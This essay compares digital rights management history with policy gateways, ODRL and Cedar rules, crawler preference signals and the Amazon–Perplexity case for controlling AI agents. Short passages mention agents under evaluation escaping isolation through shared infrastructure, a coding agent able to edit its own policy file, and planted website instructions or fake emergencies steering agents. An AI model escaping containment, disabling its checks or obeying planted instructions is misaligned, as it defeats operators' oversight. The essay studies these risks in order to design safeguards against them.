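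By May 2005 MPEG LA had offered to cut the phone fee by 35% and to replace the 1% with a charge of at most 25 cents per customer per year. Even so, The Register's *Mobile operators fight DRM corner* (2005) estimated the cost to the industry at about a billion dollars a year. The operators found the new terms "unacceptable", according to CDRinfo's *GSM Association rejects revised phone DRM rates* (2005), and looked for other systems. The matter was still unsettled in February 2007, when Intertrust undercut the joint licence by pricing its own patents separately, according to The Register's *Intertrust offers cut price DRM patents for OMA and Marlin* (2007).

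ContentGuard's own language, XrML, fared no better as an open standard. OASIS formed a committee to develop it in March 2002, but the committee dissolved in August 2004. Patent disputes had slowed the committee's work. Some observers also blamed arguments over how the language should represent consumers' rights under copyright law.

Patents are less likely to hold back rules for agents. Xerox's original application dates from 1994, so any patent granted on it has expired. Cedar is open source. Newer patents on agent software could still be an obstacle.

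### Music stores, licence servers and a deleted book

Online music stores enforced a few fixed limits. Apple's iTunes restricted which players a song would work on and how many times a customer could burn a playlist to CD. Microsoft's MSN Music allowed each song on up to five computers, according to Streaming Media's *When DRM Key Servers Vanish Where Do Users Turn*.

The record companies began to drop these limits in 2007, when EMI let Apple sell its songs without copy protection. Apple's *Changes Coming to the iTunes Store* (2009) announced that all four major labels were now doing the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Apple offers variable pricing, more DRM-free music on iTunes* (2009) reported that the change covered 8 million songs immediately, with another 2 million to follow by the end of March. Customers could remove the copy protection from songs they already owned for 30 cents each.

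Customers of other stores had meanwhile learned how much their purchases depended on the seller. A protected song needed a key from the store's licence server whenever its buyer changed computers. In 2008 Microsoft announced that MSN Music's server would stop issuing keys after 31 August. EFF, an online civil liberties group, pointed out that customers would lose their music if they bought a new computer or even upgraded the operating system on an old one. After complaints, Microsoft promised to keep issuing keys until at least the end of 2011, Streaming Media reported. Yahoo planned to shut its server in September 2008. A week after telling its customers, it offered them coupons for unprotected copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo rethinks, offers refunds for DRM-wrapped songs* (2008).

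In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had sold them through Amazon's store didn't hold the rights. Amazon refunded the price, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, later apologised.

A better rights language wouldn't have prevented any of this. The stores' rules were simple, and their software applied them as intended. Customers lost out because the seller kept control of the keys or the device after the sale.

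### What lasted

Copy protection is still standard in streaming video. Browsers pass messages between a video service and the protection software through Encrypted Media Extensions, which W3C made a web standard in 2017 and which contains no rights language. In Google's Widevine, one of the main protection systems, a licence consists of a few settings for whether the viewer may play the video, whether the device may store it, how long the permission lasts, and how strongly the device and its connection to the screen must protect the picture. No setting covers quoting a scene in a review. A single Cedar policy could express all of these settings as conditions.

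Streaming also suits what customers expect. In *Yahoo Not Only Shutting Music Store, But Orphaning DRM Buyers*, Kramer contrasts subscribers, who lease music and don't expect to have it after the service closes, with buyers, who think they have acquired something. Film subscribers likewise expect to lose access when they stop paying. Streaming video already requires the service to be online, so a licence server adds little further dependence.

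This history is weaker evidence against rich rights languages than it may look, because sellers hardly used them. Arnab and Hutchison (2007), in *Persistent Access Control*, cite the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, who observed that DRM systems had never implemented many of XrML's features, such as the transfer of rights from one person to another. The phones used part of ODRL, and the music stores needed little more than a few numbers. Sellers apparently saw little profit in the elaborate terms available to them, which gives some support to simple permit-or-deny rules for agents. But a film service mainly wants to be paid and to limit copying, whereas the invoice company wants its finance officer to be told about every payment. No streaming licence had to include a similar requirement.

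### Policies that don't reduce to code

*The Technical and Legal Dangers of Code-Based Fair Use Enforcement* (Erickson and Mulligan, 2004) identifies four ways in which automatic enforcement of a social policy can go wrong. The policy may not be reducible to code, and even if it is, automation may change its effect. Enforcement may be too weak to withstand attack. Someone may also use the technology to stop people from exercising their legal rights. The paper is about copyright, but we can check whether each problem also applies to agents.

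Copyright exceptions depend on who is using a work and why, and a player can observe neither. That was half of Felten's case against a "judge on a chip". Two members of the OASIS committee, Aaron Burstein and Dean Rowan, showed that a more expressive language wouldn't have been enough. In their example from 2002, preserved in OASIS's *General permissions expressions in XrML*, a critic buys a recording and wants to include excerpts in a published review. XrML offered three ways to express the permission, and they rejected each one:

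- The record company could grant it. But the exception matters precisely when the company won't.
- The critic could issue it. But the player would ignore it unless the record company trusted the critic to issue permissions.
- A third party such as the government could issue it. But the record company would have to trust that party, which would need to write rules for particular works and situations, and the critic would lose time, money and privacy.

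Mulligan and Burstein, in *Implementing Copyright Limitations in Rights Expression Languages*, trace the difficulty to the fact that these are "permission languages", in which nobody has any right until someone specifically grants it. Copyright law, by contrast, gives the owner certain exclusive rights, limits them with many exceptions, and leaves much ordinary use, such as reading a book twice, unregulated. When a seller replaces the law's rules with rules written in such a language, every use the seller didn't think of or didn't like becomes impossible.

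This objection is much weaker for agents. The invoice agent's only authority to pay anyone comes from the company, so it shouldn't have powers that nobody granted. In practice, though, default deny still blocks useful work that whoever wrote the rules didn't foresee, as happened when the Slack agents could no longer open a colleague's link.

The problem of crude proxies also applies to agents. MSN Music couldn't detect personal use, so it limited the number of computers to five. That rule would stop a careful owner from using a sixth computer but allow someone else to share songs with four friends. The invoice company's test for a changed bank account is also a crude proxy, which flags some legitimate cases and misses some improper ones.

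The company is in a better position than the music stores, though, because it wrote clause 4 and can change it, whereas a music store couldn't change copyright law to fit its software. If a test holds too many good invoices, the company can adjust the test, or drop the rule if it decides it isn't needed. Erickson and Mulligan themselves thought that automatic enforcement might suit narrow policies inside a business, such as rules for handling confidential documents, and clauses 1 and 2 are policies of that kind.

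### Automation that changes what a policy does

Erickson and Mulligan illustrate the second problem with a red traffic light. The rule is exact, and a machine can easily detect the light's colour. Yet few people would want cars that physically can't pass a red light, because drivers sometimes have good reason to, such as avoiding a crash or getting a sick passenger to hospital. Cities instead use cameras and fines, so the driver can act first and contest the fine afterwards.

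Copyright used to work in a similar way. People tried new uses, owners sued over some of them, and courts decided which were fair. A player that blocks every use courts haven't already approved would keep new uses from reaching the courts, and Erickson and Mulligan feared that this would stop the law from developing.

Companies also have rules that they don't expect staff to follow in every case. Suppose the electricity company sends a final demand for 5,010 euros on a Friday afternoon, after the finance officer has gone home. A sensible clerk with a 5,000 euro limit might pay it and explain on Monday. If an agent has taken over the clerk's job, the gateway will refuse the payment, and the company could lose its electricity. The limit is therefore stricter for the agent than it was for the clerk, although nobody changed it.

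The camera-and-fine approach doesn't transfer well to the agent itself, because a fine doesn't deter it and the company may not get a wrong payment back. If the agent could break the limit in an emergency, attackers could easily exploit this by planting a message that describes a false one. So the company is right to prevent the payment rather than just record it, but a person should be able to make an exception.

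The company has one advantage over the courts because it can review what was refused. No judge heard about it when a music player refused a fair use, but the gateway can log each refusal for the finance officer to read. If the officer sees the same kind of legitimate payment fail every month, they can change the rule.

### Enforcement that the restrained party can defeat

The best-known argument that copy protection would fail comes from *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from handing over a disc to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users will always get hold of any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link people to each other.

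It follows that protection has to hold everywhere, since one unprotected copy can supply everybody else. Suppose a million people buy a film, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of producing an unprotected copy. If those chances are independent, the probability that the film stays protected is

$$(1-0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-10},$$

or about 1 in 22,000. The other players may go on enforcing their licences perfectly, but by then they restrain only people who chose to pay.

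Payments don't spread this way. If attackers got past the gateways of ten out of a thousand companies, those ten would lose money and the other 990 would be no worse off. A company can therefore benefit from a good gateway even if it is imperfect. This advantage over digital rights management is smaller if all thousand companies use the same product, because an attack that works against one gateway may work against the rest.

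Confidential information is closer to the film. Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their analysis because only a few people normally have them, but an agent may have access to them too. If it emails the company's price list to a competitor, the gateway can't get the list back by refusing later requests. Rules for outgoing messages therefore need to be stricter than rules for payments that the company can cap or dispute.

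The main difference between DRM and controls on a company's agent is who holds the machine that enforces the rules. Arnab and Hutchison observe that ordinary access control works within a boundary, such as a company's network, while DRM has to work on devices outside any boundary the seller controls. A buyer's player must contain everything needed to play the song, and the buyer can examine it for as long as they like. The invoice company can run its gateway on a separate machine and keep the bank credentials there. The agent then sends a request and gets an answer without having access to the program that decides.

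The company loses this advantage if it runs the agent and the controls in the same place. A coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's own account may be able to edit the policy file or stop the program that reads it, and it can reach any passwords the developer has saved. Running the agent on a separate machine helps only as long as the agent stays isolated. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, agents under evaluation got around their isolation through shared infrastructure.

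It also disappears when the party that writes the rules doesn't run the agent. If a developer publishes a model's weights with a licence that forbids certain uses, each user runs the model on their own hardware and can remove any check that came with it. A software company has the same problem if it sells an agent for customers to install and wants to limit what they do with it. Both are trying to restrain the owner of the machine, as the music stores did. Their rules may still have legal force and may prevent accidents, but they won't stop an owner who is determined to break them.

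The gateway restrains the agent, but the company's own staff may bypass it. When the gateway refuses a genuine invoice, the purchasing clerk has to deal with the angry supplier. A clerk who can also log in to the bank and pay by hand will probably do so eventually. Music customers had the same motive for getting around rules that blocked reasonable uses. A gateway that refuses too much legitimate work can therefore enforce less, because people do the work outside it.

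### Technical limits on people's legal rights

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 strengthened sellers' position by making it illegal to break the protection on a copyrighted work. Armstrong (2006), in *Digital Rights Management and the Process of Fair Use*, describes how courts in 2000 and 2001 rejected fair use as a defence. A customer entitled to copy a passage could therefore break the law by getting around software that prevented the copying.

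An agent has no such entitlement against its operator. The invoice company needs the kind of remote control that angered Amazon's customers. If the agent misbehaves, the company should be able to withdraw every permission at once without the agent's cooperation.

But the rules for an agent can also affect people who had no part in writing them. One airline policy discussed earlier tells a customer-service agent not to offer compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks, and Hong and colleagues suggested enforcing this by waiting for the exact word "compensation". EU law entitles passengers to compensation for many long delays, whatever words they use to ask. If a passenger phrased the request differently, the airline's software would stop the agent from offering compensation, under a rule the passenger can't see. The passenger can still complain or sue, just as a music buyer could, but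 many people won't bother over a small sum.

*Supporting Limits on Copyright Exclusivity in a Rights Expression Language Standard* (Mulligan, Burstein and Erickson, 2002) proposed that users be able to claim a right in the same language that sellers use to state permissions. An issuing agency could then unlock the claimed use. Erickson and Mulligan later called this a limited ability to "challenge the code". The airline could offer something similar by adding a rule that when a passenger claims a legal right, the agent may never close the conversation and must pass it to a person. A model would have to recognise the claim, because passengers would not express it in ODRL. Airlines have little commercial reason to add such a rule, just as copyright owners had little reason to adopt the proposal.

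If the invoice company rents its policy engine from an outside vendor, it depends on that vendor as Yahoo's customers depended on Yahoo. Under default deny, every payment stops if the engine shuts down. Unlike the music buyers, the company can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the policies and records in a form that another engine can read. An open-source language makes this easier. If the policies were stored only in the vendor's private format, the company would have to write them again.

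### A third party for the exceptions

In 2001, Dan Burk and Julie Cohen, two American law professors, published the most detailed plan for allowing exceptions in DRM. Every protected work would come with automatic permissions based on what people customarily do for private, noncommercial purposes, and anyone could use these immediately and anonymously. For any other use, a person would apply to a trusted third party that held keys to the work. Burk and Cohen suggested the Library of Congress for this role because it knows copyright, already receives deposited copies, and has a tradition of protecting readers' privacy.

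The plan also gave owners reasons to take part. An owner who left out the automatic permissions couldn't enforce the copyright. An owner who didn't deposit keys would lose legal protection against circumvention, so people could break the lock for lawful purposes without penalty. All of this required new legislation. In 2006, Armstrong found no existing system that clearly matched the plan's design.

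Armstrong's main objection is that fair use has never required anyone's permission, so a critic can quote a book without first applying to a library. The plan would also protect privacy least where people need it most. The automatic layer would cover routine cases, but someone who wanted to quote the heart of a controversial work would have to identify themselves and explain why.

The invoice company's arrangement has the same two layers. The gateway permits routine payments automatically, and irregular ones go to the finance officer. The differences mostly favour the company:

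| | Burk and Cohen's plan | Approval by the finance officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A person exercising a legal right | An agent using a power that the company lent it |
| Who decides | A public body independent of the copyright owner | An employee of the company that wrote the rule |
| What approval releases | A key to the work | One payment, to one supplier |
| Main cost | Privacy, delay and spontaneity | Delay and the officer's attention |

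The agent has no privacy to protect from its employer, and it loses no entitlement by having to ask permission. The officer can also give a narrower approval than the Library could. Someone given a key to a film might also use it for purposes they hadn't stated, but the gateway can restrict an approval to invoice 17.

The officer is less suitable where the exception protects an outsider. The Library of Congress would be what Armstrong calls a disinterested party. If the airline's agent refers a passenger's claim to an airline employee, the reviewer works for the party that would have to pay. For such claims, a regulator or an independent complaints body is closer to what Burk and Cohen proposed.

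The electricity bill also shows that approval in advance is a problem when the officer is away, as may happen. Armstrong preferred a different approach, based on work by Dutch computer scientists. Their system would let users claim a right that the owner hadn't granted, go ahead at once, and leave a record for someone to review later. Letting the agent do this would be reckless, for the reasons given above, but the company could let a clerk do it, using a login that the agent can't reach. The clerk would enter a name and a reason, the gateway would release that one payment, and the officer would see the entry on Monday morning. The payment would also count towards the daily three, unlike one made through the bank's website.

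## Machine-readable terms published for other parties' agents

Unlike the invoice company, which runs both its own agent and the gateway that enforces its rules, a website that publishes terms for visiting agents usually runs neither. Xerox designed its rights language for a similar situation, in which a publisher stated terms and relied on somebody else's equipment to enforce them.

Suppose Brandt Paper has a customer website where the invoice company's agent downloads invoices and price lists. Brandt Paper wants visiting agents to make at most 100 requests an hour and to delete its price list after a month. It can enforce the hourly limit because its own server receives the requests and can stop answering them, but it can't see whether the price list has been deleted from the invoice company's computers.

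### ODRL contracts in European data spaces

In a data space, companies exchange data under shared technical and legal rules. Two European bodies that write such rules, Gaia-X and the International Data Spaces Association, use ODRL. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (Manab, Quaranta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Association requires ODRL for all usage-control policies in its protocol. These decisions by standards bodies don't show how many companies have exchanged data under an ODRL contract.

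Gaia-X's *Policies* uses ODRL for contracts and access-control languages for runtime rules. A data provider makes an offer, the two parties negotiate, and they sign a contract whose terms are in ODRL. Each party then derives runtime rules for its own systems from the contract, in a language such as Rego or XACML. A company can therefore use both a rich language and a simple one, but it has to translate correctly from one to the other.

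The contract contains access policies, which the provider itself checks before releasing the data, and usage policies, which apply afterwards on the recipient's side. Usage policies can limit how often, where or for what purpose the recipient uses the data, or require the recipient to delete the data or encrypt any copies it passes on.

International Data Spaces Association's *Extension of Policy Classes* has a sample agreement with a deletion duty much like Brandt Paper's. Adapted to a 30-day limit, the duty looks like this:

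```json
"duty": [{
  "constraint": [{
    "leftOperand": "event",
    "operator": "gt",
    "rightOperand": { "@id": "odrl:policyUsage" }
  }],
  "action": [{
    "rdf:value": { "@id": "odrl:delete" },
    "refinement": [{
      "leftOperand": "delayPeriod",
      "operator": "eq",
      "rightOperand": { "@value": "P30D", "@type": "xsd:duration" }
    }]
  }]
}]
```

The constraint places the deletion after the use of the data, and `P30D` means 30 days. But the duty is attached to a permission, so a strict engine would require the recipient to delete the price list before reading it. The `inform` duty in clause 3 has the same problem.

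The same sample allows use only for certain purposes, including "Educational Use", a kind of condition that Xerox had excluded. The Association's format lets the policy include the address of a service that supplies the fact needed to check a condition. For a purpose, though, the provider will usually have to rely on the recipient's own account of what it is doing.

The sample also requires the recipient's connector, the software it uses to exchange data, to have one of two approved security levels. This resembles Xerox's reliance on trusted players and has the same weakness, since the recipient owns the computer. The provider of business data is still better off than a record company was, because it knows who the recipient is, has a signed contract with it, and deals with far fewer customers.

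Digital credentials can strengthen identity checks. Gaia-X is working on an ODRL profile for checking signed statements about a company, such as its VAT number or the region of its registered address. A provider could use it to deal only with companies registered in northern France or Brussels. But a registered address doesn't show where the company's servers are or what it does with the data.

Errors in a policy also do more harm when two companies rely on it. One of Gaia-X's examples permits use where the location "is none of" France and Spain, so the recipient may use the data anywhere else. But according to the accompanying explanation, use is forbidden outside those two countries. If the provider's lawyer relied on the explanation and the recipient's engine enforced the code, each company would think the other had broken the contract.

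Language models can introduce a different kind of error. Manab and colleagues cite a finding that models writing ODRL have used `odrl:location` where the standard term is `odrl:spatial`. A person would understand `odrl:location`, but the other party's software would not recognize it. Their method avoids this by deriving the rules from a company's existing process diagrams. It produced valid ODRL for five sample diagrams, though it lost the meaning of a loop in one.

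### Two proposals for AI agents

W3C's *ODRL AI Vocabulary Profile* would add AI-related actions to ODRL. In its example, a dataset's owner allows AI training for research and development but prohibits "AI augmentation". The draft is marked as very early and incomplete, and it formally defines only data mining and indexing, not the two actions in its example. It also lists four existing vocabularies for AI use, which W3C describes as different, overlapping and not interoperable. A fifth vocabulary could help if it mapped the other four to each other, as W3C has begun to do for data mining.

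The UIM Protocol applies ODRL to agents that call web services. Its *ODRL Vocabulary* calls the operations that a service offers "intents". The sample policy lets an agent execute up to 1,000 intents an hour, for one US cent each, if it signs its requests with a cryptographic key.

A service could enforce all of these conditions at its own server by counting requests, checking signatures and withholding results until the agent has paid. The same vocabulary also has terms for how long an agent's operator may keep data and how the operator may use it, but the service can't observe either.

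UIM's policies also differ from ordinary ODRL. They use the deprecated action `pay` and put the price in an `amount` property, where ODRL would use a refinement on `payAmount`. General ODRL software would therefore need special support for UIM to apply the terms.

Neither document names a website or an agent that uses its vocabulary, and both use placeholder addresses in their examples. The documents show that ODRL can be extended to express such terms, but not that publishers or agent makers want this.

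### Simpler signals for crawlers

Most machine-readable terms on the web are much simpler than ODRL. A website's owner can place a text file called robots.txt at the site's top level to ask all crawlers, or particular ones, to stay out of some or all of its pages. A crawler is a program that collects pages for the company that runs it, for example to build a search index or train a model. The file does not block crawlers that ignore it.

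Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a site add a line to its robots.txt file that points to a separate licence file, which states permitted uses and a price. RSL's sample licence permits AI training on all of a site's pages in return for a subscription. RSL is therefore a small rights expression language. Its supporters include Cloudflare, Akamai, Reddit and Yahoo, but few news publishers have adopted it. IPTC's *RSL — License*, a count by a standards body for the news media, found the line in the robots.txt files of 2 out of 502 publishers, the Guardian and Germany's Bild.

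This figure measures how many publishers use the signal, not how many crawlers obey it. A publisher can partly check compliance by comparing its server log with its robots.txt file, but a crawler that hides its identity is hard to count. The log also can't show whether a page fetched for a search index later became training data.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has had more trouble agreeing on what the signals should mean. It set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025 and hoped to finish by September. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports that the final call for comments that month drew a response the group's leaders hadn't anticipated. According to slides from the group's next discussion, the call had failed, but consensus on a preference about AI training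 was possible.

The draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, dates from August 2026, and the IETF posted a further version in September. The August draft still carries a note that it doesn't reflect the group's consensus. It has only two categories, and a site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data would write:

```text
train-ai=n, search=y
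```

"Search" covers services that direct people to a page and link to it, but not summaries of the page. If the invoice company's agent reads Brandt Paper's website to check a price, that is neither training nor search, so the site's preference is "unknown". The draft leaves each recipient to decide what to do in that case.

Under the IETF draft, "disallowed" takes precedence when a site's statements conflict, much as a `forbid` policy does in Cedar. Software that follows the draft must ignore labels and parameters it doesn't recognise, whereas ODRL software must stop when it meets an unfamiliar profile. If a later version of the draft let sites write `train-ai=y;paid` to allow training for a fee, older software would ignore `paid` and treat the training as free.

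Keller and Thomson acknowledge that whoever receives a preference signal "has a choice whether to follow" it, and that preferences "are not a security mechanism".

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

An agent that acts for a user raises a different problem from a crawler, because it may work inside the user's own account. Amazon, whose terms restrict such agents, sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon alleged that the assistant broke its terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The suit relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers.

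Amazon won at first, when a district court in March 2026 barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained there. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access after Amazon had sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. It made no difference to that court whether customers had allowed Perplexity's assistant into their accounts.

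The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the order on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts the court relied on. Comet runs on the customer's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click, and only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

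The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent. But they limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in these two laws and to the facts of the case. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, but the court refused on 10 September, leaving it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed.

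For now, a company in the Ninth Circuit's territory doesn't break these computer-access laws just because its agent ignores a website's terms while running on a customer's machine. The result could differ if the agent's browser runs on its maker's servers, because the maker's computers would then contact the website directly. The ruling doesn't void the terms, so the website still has a claim against its own customer, who agreed to them.

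That would suit Brandt Paper reasonably well. If the invoice company's agent broke the website's terms, Brandt Paper could complain to a known business customer whose account it can close. Amazon would have to pursue individual shoppers over small purchases, and would probably rather keep them as customers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, warns that if websites add more such contracts, people could incur legal liability by visiting a service without first checking whether they have permission.

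### What gives published terms force

Amazon used a more direct method in its dispute with Meta. In September 2026 it asked Meta to stop its new assistant, Muse, from shopping on Amazon. Meta declined, although the two companies are business partners. Amazon then stopped the purchases by blocking Muse, although the message that users saw when they sent Muse to the store cited the contract. It said that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

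Amazon complained that Muse, too, doesn't identify itself while browsing. That makes a block harder to maintain. A password proves which customer an account belongs to but can't show whether the customer or an agent is using it. UIM's signed requests would let an honest agent prove what it is, but an agent posing as a person wouldn't sign. Amazon still recognised Muse, so agents that don't identify themselves can sometimes be detected.

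The force behind a term depends on who can observe a breach. For Brandt Paper's website, it would look like this:

| Term | Who can observe a breach | What Brandt Paper can do |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 requests an hour | Brandt Paper | Refuse further requests |
| One cent per request | Brandt Paper | Withhold the page until the agent pays |
| Agents must identify themselves | Brandt Paper, in some cases | Block the agent or close the account |
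| Delete the price list after a month | The invoice company | Sue for breach of contract, if it finds out |

A machine-readable notice can have legal force even without a contract. EU copyright law lets owners use one to opt their works out of text and data mining, except mining for scientific research. A crawler's operator that ignores a valid notice in the EU may infringe copyright, but the same notice may have no legal effect in another country. To enforce the opt-out, the owner must still discover the copying and prove it.

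Reputation is the weakest of these. It can't restrain the operator of a crawler that nobody can identify. It may restrain a company that depends on publishers' goodwill, but Meta's refusal suggests that even a business relationship may not be enough when an agent's usefulness is at stake.

### What a formal language adds for a willing reader

A formal language can make it much easier for a willing operator to follow a website's terms, though it can't make an unwilling one obey. If the invoice company's agent visits hundreds of suppliers' websites, no employee will read the terms of each. The company's gateway could read Brandt Paper's limit of 100 requests an hour, turn it into a rule and enforce it without involving the model.

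A language model could read the same terms in ordinary prose, and may handle unusual conditions better that way. But an agent that obeys instructions it finds on websites will also obey instructions an attacker puts there. Formal terms reduce this danger if the gateway alone reads them and acts only on a fixed list of terms. For example, a hostile website that publishes `train-ai=n` can at most keep its pages out of a training set.

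Terms that require the agent to do something are riskier. A website could publish a UIM-style duty to pay 4,000 euros for opening a page, and an agent that performed every duty would pay. The invoice company's own policy therefore has to take precedence over any website's terms. Clause 1 would block this payment unless the website belonged to an approved supplier, and even then the company would want a much lower limit on such fees.

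Formal terms can also help in a dispute. If both companies signed an ODRL agreement and kept their request logs, they could establish whether the agent exceeded 100 requests in an hour without arguing about what "excessive use" means. The contract would have to specify which engine or definition of ODRL applies. For the price list, the parties would still need evidence of what happened on the invoice company's computers. Brandt Paper could ask for a right to audit those computers, which is an ordinary contract term and needs no rights language.
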